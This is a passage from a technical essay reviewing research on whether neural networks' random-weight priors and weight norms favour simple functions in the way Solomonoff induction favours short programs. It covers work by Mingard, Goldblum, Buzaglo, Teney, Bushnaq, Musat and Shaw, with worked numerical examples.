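Mingard and colleagues varied the bias towards simple functions without changing the architecture, by changing the spread of the random weights. Their main networks used tanh, an S-shaped function, to transform each neuron's output, and they drew the weights from bell curves with standard deviations σ from 1 to 8. As σ grows, such networks pass from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias was weaker in more chaotic networks. Changing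 σ had little effect on networks that used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Modestly weakening the bias towards simple functions has a large effect because complex functions are so numerous. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and every level of complexity receives about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind at σ = 1. If the probability instead falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 receive 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much total probability as functions of complexity 20, and a typical draw is complex.

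For example, Mingard and colleagues estimate that in the networks at σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But the average function has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A hundred million draws would have about a three in a million chance of including a particular one of them.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows until every training row was correct, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing. Across 1,000 random starting points per target, networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than networks with σ = 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. The networks with σ = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those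 with σ = 8 learned functions more complex than it.

In another test with 100 training rows, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity hardly changed the error of the networks at σ = 1, because they rarely produced solutions more complex than the target. The unbiased learner's error rose steadily with the limit.

The same pattern appeared in image classification. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 generalised worse as σ and the number of layers increased. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of small weights shrank.

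Changing σ is a better test than comparing unrelated architectures, because little else differs between the networks. However, larger starting weights also affect how training proceeds, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of the function prior. Whether trained networks match that prior at all is a separate question.

### Zipf's law

The curve in which probability is proportional to 1/rank is called Zipf's law, a name that comes from the study of word frequencies in text. If about 2^K functions have a complexity of at most K, a function of complexity K ranks near 2^K, so a probability of 2^(−K) is about one over its rank. The law is easy to test because it requires only counts, not a measure of complexity.

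Mingard offers a proof that efficient learning requires a prior of this shape. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, some error must remain, and if they fall faster, the learner underfits many targets. He also shows that Solomonoff's prior approaches Zipf's law asymptotically.

This last result is not strong support for the function-prior claim, because Zipf's law doesn't specify which functions occupy the top ranks. We could shuffle all 2¹²⁸ functions at random and give the function at rank r a probability of 1.1%/r. This prior would follow the law exactly, but a learner that used it would almost certainly do no better than chance on any target of interest. Networks and Solomonoff induction can therefore both follow the law while favouring quite different functions.

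### Untrained language models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for a similar bias in language models. They used GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, to generate sequences of ten binary symbols, drawing new random weights for each sequence. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. At least three-quarters of the 1,024 possible sequences have a complexity of 8 or more. The untrained models nonetheless generated low-complexity sequences with exponentially higher probability, and GPT-2 with its trained weights showed an even stronger bias. In samples of 100,000 sequences of length 100 from each source, both versions also produced simpler sequences on average than a uniform distribution.

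Language models had a reputation for repeating themselves. These results show that this tendency is partly present before training, so repetitive training text is not its only cause. They are much weaker evidence of a universal prior, because repetition is only one kind of simplicity. For example, a short program can generate the sequence with a 1 at each square position, but its first ten symbols, 1001000010, score 8 on this measure. Ten symbols are also too few for a fair test, because in any ordinary programming language the program for this sequence is longer than ten symbols.

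In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used a richer language but tested a trained model, GPT-3. They built number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it, and computed the probability that versions of GPT-3 assign to each sequence. This probability fell roughly exponentially with complexity. The largest version, Davinci, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than the much smaller Ada did. This result is relevant to the in-context claim and not to the function prior, because GPT-3 had already learned from a vast amount of text. The formulas also have no loops, so they cover only a small part of what programs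 can do.

### A guarantee from spare neurons

The redundancy in the two-weight example has a provable consequence in wide networks. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) suppose that a narrow teacher network computes the true function. A wider student network of the same depth has random weights, each equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero.

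Take a student with d₀ inputs and one hidden layer of d₁ neurons, and a teacher with the same inputs but only t hidden neurons. The student computes the teacher's function if t of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and all its other hidden neurons have outgoing weights of zero. The weights leading into those other neurons can then take any value. This fixes d₀t incoming weights and d₁ outgoing ones, so

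P(the teacher's function) ≥ Q^(−(d₀t + d₁)).

Suppose both networks have 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden neurons, the student has 1,000, and each weight has 16 possible values. For the student to match the teacher, 1,500 of its 101,000 weights have to be right, so the teacher's function has a probability of at least 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Any one complete setting of the student's weights has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰⁰⁰.

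Buzaglo and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for Guess & Check, the method of repeated random draws. Write p for the probability of the teacher's function. That function fits every training set, so the method needs at most about 1/p draws, and in effect it selects from a list of about 1/p functions made before the data arrived. A function that errs on a fraction ε or more of inputs fits N independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). Once N is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε, probably no bad function on the list survives. The exact theorem says that

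N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough for an error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the example above, an error below 10% with 95% confidence takes about 41,700 examples. A bound based on all the student's weights would ask for about 2.8 million.

In deeper plain networks, the student's extra width weakens the bound more. Buzaglo and colleagues show that this effect is smaller if every neuron has its own scale factor, as in many practical designs, because setting that one factor to zero switches off the whole neuron. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has an error of about 25% on ImageNet. For their bound to match that figure, there would have to be a perfect teacher with a twentieth as many channels in each layer, or about 159,000 weights, and they cannot check whether one exists.

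The theorem relies on each weight having a limited number of possible values. For continuous weights, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and requires the data to lie at least a minimum distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. On generic data, that distance was close to the limits of numerical precision, so the continuous version gave no better bound.

The inequality gives a lower bound on the probability that a randomly weighted network computes the teacher's function, which is the kind of evidence the function-prior claim lacked. However, the bound depends on how many weights a narrow network needs to compute that function, and this can differ greatly from the length of a program that computes it.

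### Changing the bias by design

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) dispute that simplicity bias is a general property of neural networks. They evaluated networks with random weights on a regular grid of inputs. For each resulting function, they measured the share of high frequencies when it is written as a sum of waves, the share of high powers when it is written as a sum of polynomials, and its Lempel-Ziv compressibility.

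ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. For tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together raised complexity. Layer width made no difference.

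Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each wave in the sum. When the weights are random, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is practically useless on ordinary tasks. Other researchers had found that small ordinary networks generalise well even when their weights are chosen by random guessing. This no longer held when Teney and colleagues substituted their unbiased design.

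They repeated the exercise with untrained GPT-2 models, averaging over 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens each. The standard architecture produced fairly simple sequences, as Goldblum and colleagues had reported. Switching the activation function to ReLU made the sequences even simpler, while tanh, sine and scaling up the signals after layer normalisation made them more complex. Any simplicity bias in transformers thus depends on the same components as in plain networks.

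Whether this shows that designers can reverse the bias depends on whether "bias" refers to the complexity of a typical draw or to the relative probability of individual functions. Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of typical draws, and a typical draw is complex even under a uniform prior, because nearly all functions are complex. The chaotic networks of Mingard and colleagues usually computed complex functions, even though each simple function remained vastly more probable than the average one. The architectures that Teney and colleagues describe as biased towards complexity may likewise favour simple functions, but too weakly to outweigh the number of complex ones. The typical draw matters more for a learner, so their practical conclusion stands. A network's simplicity bias depends on choices that engineers made, probably because those choices worked well on real data.

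The choices also affect what networks learn. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on whether dividing their sum by M left a remainder of at most M/2. Teney and colleagues used M = 10, 7 and 4. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three values but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activations, tuned to favour more complex functions, generalised for all three.

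In another task, both a handwritten digit and the colour of a band beside it predicted the right answer during training. Networks with a stronger bias towards simplicity relied on the colour, and networks learned the digit best at an intermediate level of complexity.

### Does Lempel-Ziv complexity stand in for program length?

Sterkenburg singles out Mingard and colleagues for treating their complexity measure as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. He argues that they found a prior resembling that of a popular compression algorithm. He grants that this is interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use or even meaning in presenting it as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior.

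Mingard and colleagues reply in effect that other complexity measures give similar results, and the three measures used by Teney and colleagues also agreed closely. But these comparisons mostly involve functions that random networks produce. The measures could agree on those functions and still disagree on functions that have short programs but that networks rarely produce. Those are the functions that matter for a universal prior.

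Parity, which returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, is such a function. A program can compute it by counting, however many inputs there are. With 20 inputs, its truth table has 1,048,576 rows, but the program needs a few hundred bits at most. Parity is also simple by Lempel-Ziv measures, because its table is repetitive. In the usual order of inputs, the table consists of four blocks in the pattern A, B, B, A, so the second half repeats blocks from the first, and each block has the same structure inside.

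A ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons can compute the parity of 20 bits if each neuron starts to respond at a different number of ones and their contributions alternate in sign. A student with 100 hidden neurons and 64 possible values per weight computes parity if 521 of its weights and biases have the right values, at six bits each. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues therefore implies that random weights compute parity with a probability of at least 2⁻³¹²⁶. The probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ under a uniform prior on functions, so random weights make parity far more likely than a typical function.

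Even so, this floor is thousands of bits below what a universal prior on an ordinary programming language would guarantee, and the gap widens with the number of inputs. Each hidden neuron needs its own copy of the same incoming weights, so the number of weights that must be right grows with the square of the number of inputs. A program can reuse a single instruction in a loop, so it grows by only a few bits as inputs are added.

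The true probability could be higher than the floor, but one result in Mingard's thesis is evidence against this. He studies a simplified network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to a type of logical formula, a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "inputs 1 and 3 are on, or input 2 is off". The function prior of these networks exponentially favours functions with short formulas, and functions that need long ones are not learnable. Parity needs the longest formula of all. Flipping any single input changes the answer, so every condition must include every input, and with 20 inputs the list has 524,288 conditions. Parity is simple when measured by program length or Lempel-Ziv complexity, but under the function prior of these networks it is about as complex as a function can be.

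The remainder task of Teney and colleagues gives similar evidence for ordinary ReLU networks. Programs for M = 10, 7 and 4 differ in one number and have almost the same length, but the networks generalised in only one of the three cases. Those networks were trained, so training may partly explain the result.

Sterkenburg is therefore right that a bias under one computable measure does not establish a bias under program length, but he understates the importance of the finding. Lempel-Ziv complexity was defined long before anyone applied it to networks, so the measurements could have come out differently, and they help to predict which targets a network will learn from few examples. They support a real simplicity bias, though not a universal one.

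Another, more basic obstacle is that networks of fixed size can perform only a limited amount of computation on each input. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this prevents transformers, like nearly all standard architectures, from carrying out many simple algorithms that would generalise well. If a function has a short program but needs more steps than the network has, no setting of the weights computes it, so its probability is zero. Solomonoff's prior gives that function positive probability, so the network's prior cannot dominate Solomonoff's. Proofs of a closer link between the two therefore start from networks that can run arbitrary programs.

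## Proofs that link network weights to program length

An ordinary feedforward network applies each layer once, so it takes the same number of steps on every input. Its nearest counterpart in the theory of computation is a circuit, a wiring diagram of simple gates in which each gate acts once. A program, however, can repeat instructions. To compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), a circuit of gates that return 1 when their two inputs differ needs 19 gates for 20 bits and 999,999 for a million, while a program that loops over the bits hardly grows.

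A transformer uses the same weights and the same number of layers for inputs of different lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) state the resulting limit in their title, *Log-Precision Transformers Are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. A threshold gate returns 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. A family of circuits has constant depth if the longest path from input to output stays within a fixed length, however many inputs there are.

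The limit disappears if a transformer can keep working on its own output. A looped transformer does this by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) shows how such a network can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape. Each position in the transformer's context serves as one cell of the tape. One neuron marks the cell the machine is reading, and others hold the machine's internal state. At every step, two attention heads (components that move information between positions) copy the needed information from the neighbouring cells, and the layers after them compute what to write and which way to move. The context grows by one position per step, so the simulated machine never runs out of tape.

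A language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers is also looping, because it reads each symbol it has written before producing the next. Musat cites Li and Wang (2025) for a proof that such a transformer is Turing complete (able to carry out any computation a Turing machine can), even with a fixed number of bits per weight. Recurrent networks also reuse the same weights at every step. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm) proves that, under suitable conditions, one fixed recurrent network can approximate any computable function. Because that network is fixed, the description of the function has to come from outside it. The proofs below mostly store the description in the weights.

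Turing completeness does not establish how much of the space of weights consists of settings that run short programs, which matters for the function-prior claim. It also does not establish whether a training objective would prefer those settings, which matters for the training claim.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Daniel Murfet credits the theory to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students and collaborators in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed error shrinks.

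The two-weight network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x is a simple example. If the true function is zero everywhere and x² averages one, the network's mean squared error is w₁²w₂². A network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two unrelated inputs has an error of w₁² + w₂² on the same task. We can compare the two networks by letting both weights range over the square from −1 to 1 and measuring what share of the square gives an error below some small ε.

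For w₁² + w₂², the good settings form a disc of radius √ε around the origin, which covers a share πε/4 of the square. For w₁²w₂², the error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. The good settings fill a band around the cross, which covers a share √ε(1 + ln(1/√ε)) of the square. With ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.0079% of the square and the band covers 5.6%, about 700 times as much. With ε = 0.000001, the ratio is about 10,000.

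In general, if V(ε) is the share of the weights with error below ε, then

−log₂V(ε) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε)

for small ε, leaving out terms that grow more slowly. The number λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross. The left side is the number of bits needed to pick out a good setting from the whole square. For the disc, this rises from 13.6 bits to 20.3 as ε falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, and for the cross only from 4.2 to 7.0.

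A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over the weights incurs this many bits of extra log loss. More data justify more precision, so in the theory ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, and the extra loss grows like λ log₂N. After a million examples, the extra loss is about 20 bits for the disc and 10 for the cross. Counting weights would not distinguish the two networks, because both have two.

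Counting the weights that have to be right would not work either. If the error were w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, both weights would have to be zero for a perfect fit, but each could stray as far as about ε^(1/4) before the error became noticeable. The coefficient would be 1/2, the same as for the cross. A computation that tolerates small disturbances to its weights can therefore take up more volume than a shorter one that does not. This suggests that volume and program length may rank solutions differently.

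### Bayesian learning over weights

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) uses volumes of this kind to compare neural networks with Solomonoff induction. He had posted a first sketch, *Proof idea*, in February 2025, hoping to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. In December 2025, he added a notice that the sketch contains many mistakes and that a newer post supersedes it. *From SLT to AIT* proves less than he had hoped, but it states clearly where the proof stops.

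Suppose we run every 30-bit string as a program and give each the same prior probability, 2⁻³⁰. If a 10-bit program computes the right function, so does every 30-bit string that starts with those 10 bits, because the machine never uses the other 20. A revised version of *From SLT to AIT* notes that one can append such "garbage bits" to a short program without affecting the computation. There are 2²⁰ ways to fill the 20 unused bits, so these strings together have a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰. A uniform prior over long strings thus gives a short program as much weight as Solomonoff's prior would.

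The argument still works if the machine halts after t steps or when it runs out of s cells of memory. As with any mixture, the learner's total expected loss is at most the loss of any program p that fits within these limits, plus the length of p. Changing the reference machine adds the length of a translator to the bound, provided the new machine gets a constant multiple of the memory and a running time of order t log t.

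Bushnaq then replaces programs with weights. His network has D weights with a uniform prior over a cube of side L, and gives a probability to each label, 0 or 1. Choose any setting w* in the cube, and any tolerance ε. Let W be the set of all settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits on every possible input, and define

C(w*, ε) = −log₂(volume of W / L^D).

This is the number of bits needed to locate the function of w* in the cube to within the tolerance. The theorem is that, after N examples,

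learner's total loss ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total loss of w*,

where both losses are expected values.

The proof repeats the dominance argument with W in place of a single predictor. W has prior probability 2^(−C), and every setting in it assigns the N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* assigns them. If a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube matches w* to within 0.001 of a bit per label, then over a million examples the learner's total loss is at most 2,000 bits more than that of w*, or 0.002 of a bit per label.

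The theorem requires exact Bayesian updating. It makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, whereas the main theorems of singular learning theory assume independent draws from one distribution. The bound would still hold if a learner got pictures of animals outdoors first and indoors later. However, the condition on W is stricter, because it requires close agreement on every input, while singular learning theory requires a small average error over the training distribution. W can therefore be much smaller than the corresponding set in singular learning theory, which can make C larger. Bushnaq notes that excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, may reduce C.

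The bound offers limited protection against a change in the inputs. It caps the total over the whole sequence, so the learner could still make most of its mistakes just after the pictures move indoors. Even with a perfect w*, an allowance of 2,000 bits permits up to 2,000 mistakes. The guarantee also requires the learner to keep updating on the new labels, so it does not cover a network whose weights are fixed after training.

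### The missing step from volume to programs

Program length does not appear in the network bound. The bound holds for any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials of a fixed degree, and Bushnaq doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like one over programs. A comment under *Proof idea* had made a similar point, that Kolmogorov complexity enters such bounds only if someone chooses prior weights of 2^(−K). The unread bits answer this objection for programs, because equal prior weights on strings already produce 2^(−K), but someone has to prove that network weights behave the same way.

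Bushnaq states what is missing as two conjectures. By the first, induction over bounded programs does about as well as the network, apart from the cost of describing the architecture. He thinks something like this is true, since a computer with enough time can simulate any network to any precision. By the second, the network does about as well as induction over bounded programs:

network learner's loss ≤ length of p + cost of building the machine in the network + Nε + loss of p,

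for every program p that the bounded machine can run. This is what the function-prior claim needs. Together the conjectures would make switching from programs to networks almost as harmless as switching programming languages. But Bushnaq calls the second one likely false for arbitrary architectures.

He first expected it to hold for every architecture that can simulate a bounded universal machine, such as a transformer that writes out intermediate steps. This was harder to prove than he expected, because every weight in a transformer takes part in the calculation, whereas bits that a Turing machine never reads cannot affect its output. The weights that store no program therefore have to be harmless whatever values they take. His constructions ensure this, but they introduce a factor greater than one that multiplies the program's length.

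Multiplying program length by a factor weakens the guarantee more than adding a constant does. If the factor were 3, a 10-bit program would have a guaranteed share of only 2⁻³⁰, and a 10,000-bit program one of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰. The extra length would be 20 bits for the short program and 20,000 for the long one, so no single translator of fixed length could account for it. The learner's regret would still be finite and proportional to the program's length, which would be a respectable guarantee. The factor may also come more from the constructions than from the networks. *Challenge* (2026), a post about networks that memorise facts, reports that the capacity of networks with hand-coded weights grows in proportion to their size, as it does for trained ones, but that trained networks fit more facts into the same number of weights. A hand-built construction gives only an upper limit on the extra length,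 so the true figure may be lower.

Nobody has yet measured C for a realistic network. Bushnaq asks whether the sampling methods for estimating learning coefficients could measure it, but leaves the question open. The volume argument also describes Bayesian learning, whereas practitioners train networks with gradient descent. A comment on *Simple versus short*, a post about singular learning theory, points out that Watanabe's formula for the Bayesian case has no analogue for the paths that gradient descent takes from its starting point.

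### The smallest weights that compute a function

Musat studies the size of the weights, starting from weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly after each training step. Networks trained this way tend to generalise better. Small weights may correspond to short programs, and he proves an exact version of this for one kind of network.

The network is a looped transformer whose weights are all multiples of a fixed precision δ, up to some maximum. It can have any number of neurons. Its size is the norm

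‖θ‖_p^p = |θ₁|^p + |θ₂|^p + …,

where p is at least 1. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay usually penalises. After division by δ^p, each weight of ±δ counts as one, each larger weight counts as more, and zeros are free. Write S for the result. It is at least the number of non-zero weights, and equal to that number if every non-zero weight is ±δ. For every computable function f that gives an answer on all inputs,

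smallest S that computes f ~ K(f)/log₂K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has size S. A neuron with no non-zero incoming weights does nothing useful, so we can delete it. At most about S neurons remain, and each weight matrix has at most about S rows and S columns. To write a matrix down, we first list how many non-zero weights each row contains, which takes a number of bits proportional to S. For each of those weights, we then give its column, at log₂S bits apiece, and its value. The whole description takes

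S log₂S + (a constant) × S

bits, which also covers the fixed program that reads the description and simulates the network. K(f) cannot exceed this total. A network that computes a complicated function therefore needs a large S, no smaller than about K(f)/log₂K(f).

The other half turns a program into a network by storing the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. In a b × b matrix where k entries equal δ and the rest are zero, there are at least (b²/k)^k ways to place the k entries. If that number is at least 2ⁿ, each n-bit program can have its own pattern. A non-zero entry in a large matrix therefore encodes many bits, almost all of them in its position.

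Musat also gives the network a row counter and a column counter, which it uses to read the pattern by going through the matrix entry by entry. The counters need a number of weights proportional to b, which becomes negligible compared with k for very large programs. The network copies the program into its context, then runs it on a simulated universal machine that needs the same number of weights for every program.

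In the limit, a penalty that engineers adopted for practical reasons has the same minimum as a function of program length. The result holds for every reference machine, because the effect on the ratio of the constant by which two machines differ shrinks to zero as K(f) grows. For the same reason, the theorem cannot be used to identify which machine a network of a given size resembles.

### A limit formula at 128 kilobytes

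The word "asymptotically" carries a great deal here. Take K(f) = 2²⁰, a little over a million bits or 128 kilobytes. The limit formula gives 2²⁰/20, about 52,000 non-zero weights. In the construction, Musat sets

b = n/(log₂n)² and k = n/log₂(b²/n),

rounding both up. For n = 2²⁰, b is 2,622, b²/n is about 6.56, and k comes to about 387,000. That is more than seven times the limit value, before adding the counters and the universal machine.

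Part of the gap arises because the estimate (b²/k)^k undercounts the possible patterns. An exact count shows that about 151,000 entries would be enough for the same matrix. Musat wanted a simple proof and had no reason to optimise k. But 151,000 is still almost three times 52,000, and although a larger matrix would need fewer entries, it would need more weights for its counters.

The construction's k approaches the limit formula very slowly as n grows. It is roughly n/(log₂n − 4 log₂log₂n), so it is close to the limit only when 4 log₂log₂n is small compared with log₂n. For a program of 2⁴⁰ bits, about 137 gigabytes, k is still 2.1 times the limit value. Getting within 10% requires a program of around 10¹¹³ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For smaller programs, the formula for k breaks down at n = 2¹⁶ bits, or 8 kilobytes, where b² equals n, so the denominator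 is zero and k is infinite.

The lower limit on S is imprecise too. If we ignore the term proportional to S, the equation S log₂S = 2²⁰ gives S = 65,536, a quarter more than the limit formula gives. The ignored term lowers this by an amount that depends on a constant Musat doesn't calculate. His proof therefore places the smallest norm for a program of realistic size somewhere in a wide range. Functions with programs of equal length could need quite different norms, and a function with a longer program could need a smaller norm than one with a shorter program.

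The theorem also bounds generalisation error. If a network of size S fits all N training examples, then with high probability its error on new ones is below roughly (S log₂S + CS)/N, where C is another uncalculated constant. The bound depends on the size of the weights, not their number. For S = 1,024 and a million examples, the first term gives an error of about 1%. But under the same formula, the 387,000-weight network counts as a hypothesis of at least 7.2 million bits, almost seven times the length of the program it stores. For that network, the bound becomes informative only after seven million examples.

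### Global optima and random draws

Training with weight decay minimises the loss on the data plus a coefficient times the norm of the weights. Musat also deduces that the weights with the lowest possible total give a function that compresses the data nearly as well as the best choice under a prior of 2^(−K). The ratio between the two total description lengths approaches one as the tasks become more complex.

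For this to work, the coefficient has to grow like log₂ of the task's total description length, because each non-zero weight stands for about that many bits. Nobody knows that length in advance, though people tune the coefficient by trial and error anyway. The comparison is also with a single best hypothesis, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over all of them. Finally, the result only concerns the global optimum, and Musat doesn't address whether training reaches it.

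Musat gives a qualified negative result on whether random small weights would favour short programs in the same way. He draws the weights independently from a common distribution, lets the network grow without limit, and considers its average number of non-zero weights. If that number also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a norm below any given value falls to zero. If the number settles at a finite value, almost every network drawn never produces any output. Intuitively, a handful of non-zero weights scattered over an enormous network have almost no chance of forming a path from the input to the output.

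Musat leaves open whether random draws with infinitely many non-zero weights might produce a reasonable prior over programs. A network can have a very large norm and still compute a simple function, because many of its weights may be redundant or cancel out. His result does rule out one argument for the function-prior claim, that random draws often yield networks with small norms, which run short programs.

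A closely related problem stopped Bushnaq. A program occupies only part of a network, and the rest must not interfere with it. Minimising the norm prevents interference by setting every unused weight to zero, whereas a random draw of weights avoids it only by chance. For the same reason, the guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues weakens with every spare hidden neuron.

We also can't turn the norm into a prior just by giving each function a probability proportional to β^(−S), where S is the function's smallest norm and β is some fixed number. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and their smallest norms are only about K/log₂K. However large β is, the number of functions eventually grows faster than their probabilities fall, so the total is infinite. Musat traces this to the logarithm in his theorem. The two measures of complexity can therefore have the same minimiser in the limit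 without defining similar priors.

The work is a preprint. Musat reports that he used language models extensively to find related papers, construct proofs, and help write the appendices, which contain the full constructions. He says he checked every idea carefully. Both halves of the main argument rest on familiar counting methods and are short enough for a reader to check in outline.

### Circuit size instead of program length

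Most networks in use do not loop within a single pass, so Musat's theorem does not apply to them directly. For these networks, Musat points to a result by Jacot (2025) that he describes as very close in spirit to his own. Jacot studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to its input. For any real-valued function, he bounds the smallest weight norm of a ResNet that approximates it, both above and below, in terms of the smallest number of gates in a binary circuit that approximates it.

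A function with a small circuit has a fairly short program, because the program can describe the circuit gate by gate. For a circuit of s gates, listing each gate's type and the two earlier gates or inputs that feed it takes about 2 log₂s bits per gate, plus a few more. But a function with a short program may need a large circuit if the program runs for a long time. For example, a program that scrambles its input a billion times with the same simple rule may take a few hundred bytes. Unless someone finds a shortcut, a circuit has to contain a separate copy of the rule for each repetition, so it may need billions of gates.

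Jacot's result implies that minimising a network's norm would favour functions that take little computation, whereas Musat's implies that it would favour functions with short descriptions, even if they take an astronomical number of steps to compute. The first bias seems more plausible for a network with a fixed number of layers. It also fits the evidence on parity, which has a short program but seems to be complex for randomly weighted networks.

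Neither theorem exactly covers language models that write out intermediate steps. These models loop, but between steps they must reduce their internal state to a symbol from a fixed alphabet. Musat suggests that small extra circuits could adapt his construction to this limit by writing the row and column counters in binary. If so, a model that is closer to a circuit when it answers at once would become closer to a program when it reasons at length.

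### Writing program length into the objective

Bushnaq and Musat ask whether a preference for short programs is already present in the weights or in a standard penalty. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, instead design a training objective to have this preference. They use two-part codes, a device from the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Alice wants to send Bob a list of labels, and both already have the inputs. She first sends a model and then whatever corrections Bob needs once he has it. The total cost in bits is

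−log₂α(h) − log₂p(Y | X; h),

where α(h) is the prior probability of the weights h, and p(Y | X; h) is the probability that the model with those weights gives to the labels Y for the inputs X. A 10,000-bit model that leaves 5,000 bits of corrections beats a 500-bit model that leaves 30,000.

The prior α determines how many bits each model takes to send, so it supplies the inductive bias. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if its shortest total length exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, which may depend on the other code but not on the data. They prove that such codes exist, and that the shortest total under any of them equals the minimum over f of K(f) − log₂p(Y | X; f), again up to a constant. A code built around a particular dataset can still give a much shorter total on that dataset, just as a reference machine chosen after the data can make any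 string simple.

No single transformer can have a universal code, because its layers and context are finite. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a series of ever larger transformers, with the number of layers in proportion to the allowed running time and the context in proportion to the allowed memory. They use ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, to make the attention and feedforward layers act as an interpreter for a universal Turing machine. The program is stored in adjustable weights that represent extra prompt tokens at the start of the input. They assign a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ) to weights that encode a program of ℓ bits, and zero to all other weights. As the transformers grow, the shortest total code length approaches that of a universal code, up to a constant.

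This construction puts Solomonoff's weights in by hand, which Bushnaq hopes to avoid. It proves that a suitable objective exists but doesn't establish anything about the bias of ordinary training. The prior is also a poor choice for direct use, because it rules out every network that doesn't emulate a Turing machine. Shaw and colleagues say that such emulation wastes a transformer's capacity for parallel and numerical computation, and they recommend more flexible priors. For those priors, the emulator mainly provides an upper bound on the length of the best description.

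They then build a tractable, differentiable objective. It replaces the sharp prior with a mixture of Gaussians that adapts during training, and they prove that it keeps the asymptotic guarantee. They tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had constructed a solution by hand. The objective favoured this solution, which compresses well and generalises strongly, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find any like it.

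The hand-built weights show that the network was large enough to represent a simple solution, and that this solution scored better on the objective than the one training found. The difficulty on this task was therefore in the search.

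## Does gradient training follow the prior?

Shaw and colleagues found that training can fail to follow even a preference that developers write into the objective. It could also fail to follow a preference built into the function prior. The prior explains a trained network only if training selects among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to their prior probability.

To state this premise exactly, let S be the training set and P(S) the total prior probability of all functions that fit it. Guess & Check, the method of repeated random draws, returns a particular fitting function f with probability

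P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

which is the Bayesian posterior. If only three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%, their posterior probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Now write P_SGD(f | S) for the probability that training from random weights ends at f. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. The premise is that P_SGD is close to P_B.

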